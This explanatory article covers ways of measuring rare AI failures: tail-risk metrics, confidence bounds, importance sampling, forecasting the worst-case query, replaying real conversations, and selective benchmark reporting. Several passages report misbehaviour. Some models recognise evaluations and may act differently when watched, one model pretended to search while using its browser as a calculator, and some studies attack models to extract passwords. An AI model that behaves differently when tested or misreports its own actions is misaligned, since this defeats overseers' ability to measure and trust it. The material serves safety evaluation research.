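|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | – | – | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Both systems have the same quantile loss down to the worst 0.1%, because quantile loss depends only on where the tail begins, not on how large the losses are beyond that point. A developer could truthfully report that B's 99.9th percentile loss is 1 unit.

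CVaR does separate A and B, but the size of the gap depends on the fraction of worst cases it averages. At 5% or more, that fraction includes every failure, so CVaR is just the mean divided by the fraction and adds no information. B's CVaR is then 21 times A's, the same ratio as for the mean. CVaR becomes useful only when the fraction is smaller than the failure rate. At 0.1%, B's CVaR is 1,000 times A's.

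The choice of fraction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third system, C, has 500 failures that each cost 30 units. Its mean cost is 1.5, which is worse than B's, and it is also worse over the worst 5% of cases (30 against 21). Over the worst 1%, however, it is much better (30 against 100.9). The order changes at about 3.4%, so a developer who picked the fraction after seeing the results could make either system look better.

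CVaR is also related to worst-group accuracy. Snell and colleagues note that Williamson and Menon had proposed it as a measure of fairness, because it equals the highest mean loss of any subgroup of a given size. B's figure of 100.9 means that no group with at least 1% of the test cases, named or unnamed, has a higher mean loss. The tester doesn't need group labels, but does need losses that reflect severity. If every failure has a loss of 1, CVaR is 1 for any fraction below the error rate, which shows only that all the errors might fall in one small group.

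### Guarantees for the worst cases

All these figures describe a single test, but Snell and colleagues developed a way to bound the quantile loss and CVaR on future cases, provided that these come from the same source as the test cases. The method sorts the $n$ test losses from smallest to largest and, for each one, calculates a lower limit on the share of future cases with a loss no higher than that. The limits hold for any distribution of losses, because chance affects the ranks in the same way whatever the losses are. Together, the limits define the most pessimistic distribution compatible with the data, and the CVaR of that distribution is the bound on future CVaR. A single calculation covers the mean, the quantiles and CVaR, so an auditor can choose the measure later without invalidating the result.

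They tried the method on a program that lists the objects in photographs, with a loss that balances objects missed against objects wrongly listed. At 95% confidence, the best available method guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. For CVaR over the worst tenth of the photographs, the best guarantee was 0.419, about twice the actual figure of 0.207, because a tail contains fewer cases to learn from. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) confirms that the original bounds tend to overestimate risk and describes later methods whose bounds are closer to the actual risk.

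The method also requires knowing the largest possible loss. A had no failure above 1 unit in 10,000 cases, but the formula used for recipe cards gives an upper confidence bound of 0.03% on the share of cases with larger losses. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 units, the guaranteed upper bound on CVaR over the worst 1% of cases rises from 1 to about 31. If it is a million units, the bound is about 30,000, which is too high to be useful.

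Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. ("Conformal" methods use held-out data to set a threshold that comes with a guarantee.) They want to limit the CVaR of some harm that people can rate, such as the toxicity of a response, without retraining the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each prompt in a sample, have the model write several responses. People rate how harmful each one is, and a cheap scoring program rates them too.
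2. For each possible cut-off, keep only the responses that the program scores below it, and record the worst human rating among them.
3. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all the prompts, and add a margin for chance.
4. Use the highest cut-off at which the total is within the target, as long as every lower cut-off also meets it.

In use, the model writes responses until one scores below the cut-off, or else declines to answer.

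The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and 10,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest, where the CVaR of toxicity stayed within every target they tried. The guarantee holds even if the scoring program is inaccurate, but a program that agrees less with the human ratings takes more computing time, because the model has to write more responses before one passes.

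That is an attractive property, but it was tested under simplified conditions. The test used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased version of the same classifier as the scoring program. Real raters disagree with each other and with machines in messier ways. The guarantee is also only approximate for small samples, and it no longer applies if users start sending different kinds of prompts. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) deals with one such change, in which deploying a system alters the data it later receives.

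### Is the mean at fault, or the scoring?

Averaging has a good defense against much of this criticism. If each failure is scored by how much harm it does, the mean already shows that B is 21 times as bad as A, without CVaR. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, recommends comparing options by their mean outcome once the numbers reflect how much each outcome matters. On this view, averaging is fine, and the mistake was to give a deleted database and a formatting slip the same score of zero.

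System C shows how CVaR can mislead. A company that handles 10,000 tasks a day and pays for every failure would lose about 10,500 units a day with B and 15,000 with C, so choosing C for its lower CVaR over the worst 1% would lose it an extra 4,500 units a day. If a single loss of 1,000 units would bankrupt the company, that loss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of 1, and the company should assign it a number above 1,000 before averaging.

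This defence assumes that a test can measure the mean. That is doubtful when losses have a fat tail, that is, when very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the mean then no longer summarises what matters, and that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

Suppose a system fails on 5% of cases, each failure does between 1 and 1 million units of harm, and the share of failures that do at least $x$ units is $1/x$. The mean harm per failure is then $1+\ln(1{,}000{,}000)\approx14.8$ units. A test of 10,000 cases would contain about 500 failures, and there is a 61% chance that none of them would do more than 1,000 units of harm. In those tests, the average failure does about 6.9 units of harm, less than half the true mean. The tester would have to extrapolate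 from these failures to suspect that more harmful ones were missing.

CVaR has the same problem, because it is also a mean, and over fewer cases. If the maximum loss in the example were 1,000 units instead of 1 million, the CVaR over the worst 1% of cases would be 31 units instead of 66, but the 99th percentile would still be 5. When the tail is fat, an ordinary test can reliably estimate only the quantile loss, which is also the only one of the three measures that leaves out the largest losses.

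How much this matters for AI depends on the application. Navaie is concerned with catastrophes such as a loss of human control over advanced AI, and argues that these risks are fat-tailed but doesn't measure any losses. Toxicity ratings like those Chen and colleagues used have a long tail, but they stop at 1, so no unseen response can dominate the mean. The loss from a wrong refund is limited by the price of the ticket. The damage that an agent with access to a company's systems could do is much harder to limit in this way. Navaie proposes requiring stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, which is sensible even for someone who fully accepts the expected-utility argument. The paper doesn't propose a numerical limit like aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because nobody has the data to set one.

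The mean also adds up harms to different people. A company can weigh B's ten disasters against thousands of successes, but a patient who suffers one of them can't. Hutchinson and colleagues object to the assumption that harms to different people fit on one scale, and mention a paper that measured the harm of detaining someone in units of crime prevented. They expect the assumption to hurt under-represented groups most, because the harms these groups suffer may differ in kind and they are less likely to have a member on the team that chooses the values. CVaR helps a little, since it limits how badly any group of a given size can fare on average. But it still requires a numerical value for each harm, and a supporter of expected utility could achieve something similar by giving extra weight to people who are already badly off.

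Mean cost is a good basis for a decision when one party bears all the costs, uses the system many times and knows roughly how bad a failure can get. Of these conditions, a hospital choosing a diagnostic system can be sure only that it will use the system many times.

### Who decides how bad a failure is

Weighting errors by severity requires deciding whether a deleted database is as bad as four minor errors or a thousand. Rabanser and colleagues chose their own weights and acknowledge that the choice is subjective. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes "failure budgets", which set a tolerated failure rate for each of four types of use: critical decisions, dealing with customers, internal office work and experiments. The builders of a benchmark can't set such budgets because they don't know how each reader will use the system.

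They can avoid the problem by publishing the number of failures at each level of severity, as Rabanser and colleagues did in a chart of τ-bench violations. Readers can then apply their own weights, and rough weights are often enough. Suppose the alternative to B is a system with 1,500 minor failures and no severe ones. It is only 85% accurate, but it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a severe failure is more than 101 times as bad as a minor one. A buyer can usually decide whether it is that much worse without knowing the exact ratio.

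Counting failures by severity requires rating thousands of records, a task researchers increasingly leave to a language model. The τ-bench study shows how much can depend on small choices in using these ratings. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, with instructions that 6 to 8 meant "high" severity, for problems such as exposed personal data. The researchers then classed scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. Exposing a customer's personal data would therefore normally count half as much as destroying data, even though GPT-4o had been told to rate both as at least high. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a model-based judge has reliability problems of its own, and leave checking its ratings against human ones to future work.

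Even a good judge is unreliable when severe failures are rare. Suppose a judge recognises all ten of B's severe failures but also wrongly rates 1% of the other cases as severe. It would report about 110 severe failures for B and about 100 for A, which has none. B's total cost would then seem only 10% higher than A's.

The false alarms are fairly easy to fix, because a person can reread 110 records instead of 10,000. Severe failures that the judge misses are harder to find, because a random sample small enough for people to read would probably contain none of them. Some may leave no trace in the record. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents and classed 53% as silent, meaning that no alarm or quality measure flagged the failure, and people learned of it only through an audit, a complaint or the harm itself. Publicised incidents aren't a representative sample, but a judge that sees only the agent's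 record would have little chance of rating such failures correctly.

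## Failures too rare for the test set

Even a perfect judge can rate only the failures that happen during a test, and a test covers far fewer cases than a system handles once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed language models process every day. Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million uses, while one that is right 99.999% of the time makes about ten. On a test of 1,000 cases, the better system would almost certainly get a perfect score, but the worse one would also get a perfect score 37% of the time.

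### The rule of three

The upper confidence bound from the recipe cards works for single uses of a system as well as for training runs. After $n$ tests without a failure, at an error level of 5%, it is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper also says that regulators require it for suspected side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

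| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who reports no failures in 1,000 tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.30%. If the system is used a million times a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The 0.30% is an upper limit, not an estimate, since a system that never fails would get the same figure. The limit is higher for groups with fewer tests. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests came from speakers of one language, the limit for them is about 6%.

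Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even a system that fails only once in ten million uses has a 26% chance of failing at least once in that many tests, and a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests. The tests must also resemble real use and be independent. Rewordings of one request or repeated recordings of one speaker don't count as separate trials if the system tends to handle them alike.

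Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks something harder of a clean result, namely whether it can show that a model's harm rate is $p/2$ and not $p$. A halving is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim, according to Kaur. Each clean test makes the higher rate a little less likely, and $n$ of them multiply its odds by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

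AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gets through all of them without a failure and $p=1\%$, the odds fall to about a fourteenth of their starting value. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, because the higher one would normally produce five. But with $p=0.1\%$ the odds fall only to 0.77 of their starting value, so someone who started at even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. For $p$ of one in a million, reducing the odds tenfold takes 4.6 million prompts without a failure. After checking eight test suites, Kaur concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

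### The same request, 10,000 times

Safety tests usually put many different requests to a model and take only one answer, or a few, to each. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took thousands of answers to each request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and used none of the usual tricks for getting round safety training. Each model gave one "greedy" answer to each request, choosing the most likely next word at every step, and then 10,000 answers with the normal randomness. A separate model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

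| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 230. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request it gave harmful answers to more. A buyer who compared the two using one answer per request could have picked the model that is worse at scale.

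The last column depends heavily on the judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge mistook one safe answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even for a model that never gave any. If the rate of false alarms were the same for every model, they could account for at most 17.9% of requests, which is Olmo-3-7B's result, so most of Llama's 74% would be real. The rate may differ, however, because some models probably give more borderline answers than others. The large rise is credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

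### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and it is still too few to measure rare failures accurately. If a tester estimates a failure rate $p$ by counting failures in $n$ answers, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. To measure a one-in-10,000 chance of harm on a single request to within about 10%, the tester needs a million answers to that request.

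Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a second model that gives harmful ones much more often, and then correcting for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $x$ to a certain request, $q(x)$ the probability that the second model does, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The chance of a harmful answer is

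$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the second model's answers, so a tester can estimate it from $k$ of them:

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the model under test gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the second model gives one half the time. In 1,000 answers, the model under test would probably give no harmful ones, while the second would give about 500. If the second model is 5,000 times as likely as the model under test to give each of those 500 answers, each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimate is then $500\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}\div 1{,}000$, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

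The estimate is correct on average if the second model can produce every harmful answer the first one can, but it is precise only if the second model gives those answers reasonably often. If the second model rarely gives a type of harmful answer that the first is relatively likely to give, most samples will miss that type and produce estimates that are too low, while the occasional sample that includes it will produce one that is far too high. The ideal second model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the first, but nobody can sample from it directly.

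Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to get matching results. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and it helped most for the rarest faults.

The comparison is less informative about the rarest failures because its reference was a sample of 10,000 answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the researchers excluded requests for which this sample contained no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no practical amount of plain sampling could check.

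A precise estimate for one wording is also a poor guide to the risk of other wordings. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For each of 100 requests, they then took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 new answers to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the originals.

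The method also requires access to a model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Two other methods look for rare inputs instead of rare answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs a model tends to fail on, samples more of them, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. It measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative error of about 1%.

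*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the probability of a rare failure from a model's responses alone. The method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It sends the model random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and 30% of the final prompts produce responses severe enough to count as failures, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.3$, or three in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave wastefully long answers. But the method builds its prompts piece by piece from random numbers, so they are unlikely to resemble what people type. The estimates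 also changed substantially depending on how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that do not occur in the test at all. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of 1%. If users send $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, then

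$$\text{worst-query risk}=\max_i p_i,\qquad \text{aggregate risk}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Worst-query risk is the chance that the single most dangerous query produces a bad answer. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the worst-query risk is also one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

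Both depend mostly on the highest elicitation probabilities, and extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave. Averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve. Under fairly general conditions, maxima tend towards one of three families of distributions, and one of these is the Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds $x$ is

$$S(x)=1-e^{-\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta},$$

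where $\mu$ sets its location and $\beta$ its spread. For large $x$, $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $1-e^{-\varepsilon}\approx\varepsilon$, so

$$\ln S(x)\approx-\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}.$$

This is a straight line on a graph of $\ln S$ against $x$. The same holds far out in the tail of any distribution whose maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution.

Jones and colleagues apply this to the score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with the elicitation probability $p$. They expect a Gumbel tail on this scale partly by analogy with training language models, where errors fall along a similar line as developers use more computing power. The analogy makes the method worth trying, but it doesn't prove that the line is straight.

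To make a forecast, a tester calculates the score of every test query, takes the ten highest, fits a line to them and extends it. Suppose the line shows that the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
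| 1 in a million | 0.0 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 queries covers only the first two rows, and neither looks alarming. According to the forecast, though, a million queries should include one that gets a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested their method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could word the same information in many other ways.

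Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of those errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

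For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A line through ten points moves a lot if one of them is unusual. The researchers warn that forecasts can change with the test set used. More test queries help, even though the line still uses only ten points, because the ten highest of 1,000 lie further out in the tail than the ten highest of 100. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

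In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked each for a key term, instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. Their forecasts of whether any query would draw the unwanted answer more than half the time were right 75% of the time. They expect the trend to continue to billions, but no experiment went beyond 100,000 distinct queries.

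Angell and colleagues also used their own estimates of the chance of harm to predict the worst case on unseen queries, and they report good accuracy. Their task was easier because they used 30% of their rewordings to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large. They also split the rewordings at random, so most requests must have appeared in both sets.

A later test on real prompts went much worse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts marked as toxic by the makers of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The contrast with the earlier 34% is large, although the 11 failures are not independent because the models faced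 prompts from the same collection.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx\text{noise}+\text{curvature}-\text{missing kinds}.$$

The noise comes from which queries happen to land in the test set. With ten points placed on the graph in the usual way, it tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why fewer than half of the forecasts in the original experiments were too low. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast either too high or too low. The last part of the error arises when users send a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

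They demonstrated this last effect with an experiment in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while the 891 later prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a test set without attacks describes only the ordinary prompts. This effect probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance in the same way, whereas real conversations are a mixture of many kinds.

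As a remedy, they propose training the model until the forecast fits. On new sets of toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model otherwise. But a forecast can also become accurate because the model gets worse. When they trained without their safeguards against this, the squared error in the password experiment fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

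### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) addresses the problem of unrealistic queries more directly. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. Language-model graders then count the unwanted behaviours. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, and its forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it measured after release.

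The method counts failures and doesn't extrapolate, so the limits of plain sampling still apply. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for such rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, suggests that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct for the oversampling, which is again importance sampling.

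Adversarial testing can provide evidence much faster. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do at a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. But a successful attack doesn't show how often ordinary users would cause the same failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to matter, and can miss others because they lie outside the area searched.

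### Gaps that more sampling doesn't close

Every estimate described so far holds only for queries like those in the test, but users change what they ask when a model gains new abilities, and attackers adapt to its defences. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line on the mildest type of password attack and then applied it to the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

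OpenAI's results are more reassuring about ordinary changes in use. Changes in what users asked caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5, much smaller than those caused by flaws in the simulation. But the conversations came from successive versions of the same product, and the sample excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in what a model can do.

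A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. But if it behaves well whenever it detects a test, the rule of three, which assumes independent trials, can't bound its failure rate in real use, even after three million clean results. Replayed conversations reduce this risk as long as models can't tell them from real ones.

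Finally, every method depends on what is counted as a failure. In the password experiment, the risk score covered only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum read the rest and found that one untrained model had leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. Even with a well-fitted line, a forecast based on the score would have left out nearly half of the leaks.

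Developers can search for failures they haven't defined. OpenAI has an automated auditor read the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective check, the auditor found the one new kind that the company knew of in that period. A model had used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because the behaviour was fairly common. For a later model, they predicted before release that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and a later audit of real conversations found none. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 30,000 times a day.

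## Choosing which numbers to publish

Failures that testers have already measured can still go unpublished, because the developer decides afterwards which results to publish. Before launching a model, a developer has usually trained several variants and tested them on many benchmarks with different prompts and scaffolds. The headline number comes from one variant on one benchmark, with a particular prompt, scaffold and number of attempts, and is shown beside the scores of rivals that the developer picked. If the developer made these choices after seeing the scores, the headline number will be too high even if every published number is accurate.

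### The best of ten

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That is about the noise in a test of 500 cases for a model with 87% accuracy. If $k$ scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best one exceeds their common mean by an average of

$$\sigma e_k,\qquad e_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

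where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ the chance of a value below $x$. For ten variants, $e_k$ is 1.54, so the developer can expect to announce a gain of about 2.3 points although no variant is better than the others.

Variants of one model tend to get the same cases right, so reporting only the best variant's score gains less from luck. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, that gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation for five fine-tuned variants of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks. It was typically 0.46 when they treated the individual questions as a random sample. On one of the benchmarks, it was typically 0.92 when they treated whole subjects, such as law or physics, as the sample.

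| Variants tried | Gain, independent | Gain, correlation 0.46 | Gain, correlation 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

In practice some variants really are better than others, so picking the top scorer does some good. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, the top scorer of ten independent variants scores about 3.3 points above the average. Half of that gap is real and the other half is noise, so the published score is about 1.6 points too high.

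The same thing happens when a developer searches for the best prompt or settings. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested such searches on 11 open models and found that the winning configuration's score was consistently too high. Adding an ordinary confidence interval didn't help, because the interval is centred on the same inflated score.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 50 points higher than another beats it about 57% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that the lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the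 site.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena under aliases and publish only the score of the one they released. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. Including variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

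Outsiders can't see the private scores, so Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. They also entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

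Arena replied that the spread between the simulated variants was arbitrary, and that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed only by noise. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

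The two estimates differ mostly because of the assumptions behind them about the variants. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 5 points after 3,000 votes. The simulated variants also differed in real quality, and a company that releases a better variant gives its users a better model, at least as Arena's voters judge it. So Arena is probably right that luck accounts for only a small part of a 50-point gain. But the complaint about identical copies still holds when their intervals overlap, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. A company allowed 20 tries will also tend to outrank an equally capable company that gets only one.

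Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This removes the bias only if Arena stops counting the old votes. If it adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, 60% of the bias remains.

Fresh votes also don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one the public gets. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but that many users took it for the public release, which gave plainer answers. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public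 version did much worse, according to The Decoder. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Arena now requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release.

### Launch charts

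When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its chart for a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, included scores based on 64 attempts per question, with the most common answer counted as the model's answer. An OpenAI employee objected that the chart compared these with single-attempt scores for OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix reported that with one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and its smaller version 82, while o3-mini at its high setting scored 86.6. xAI had also published the single-attempt scores, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company was copying OpenAI's practice.

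Scoring a model on the most common of its 64 answers to each question hides inconsistency. If a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts, the most common answer will be right more than 90% of the time, but a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the other 477, and the 23 were omitted because they did not run reliably on the company's systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had just scored 74.5% on all 500. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that GPT-5 had outperformed it, without mentioning the different task counts. GPT-5 solved about 357 tasks, so its score would be about 71.5% if the 23 omitted tasks all counted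 as failures. It would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Claude.

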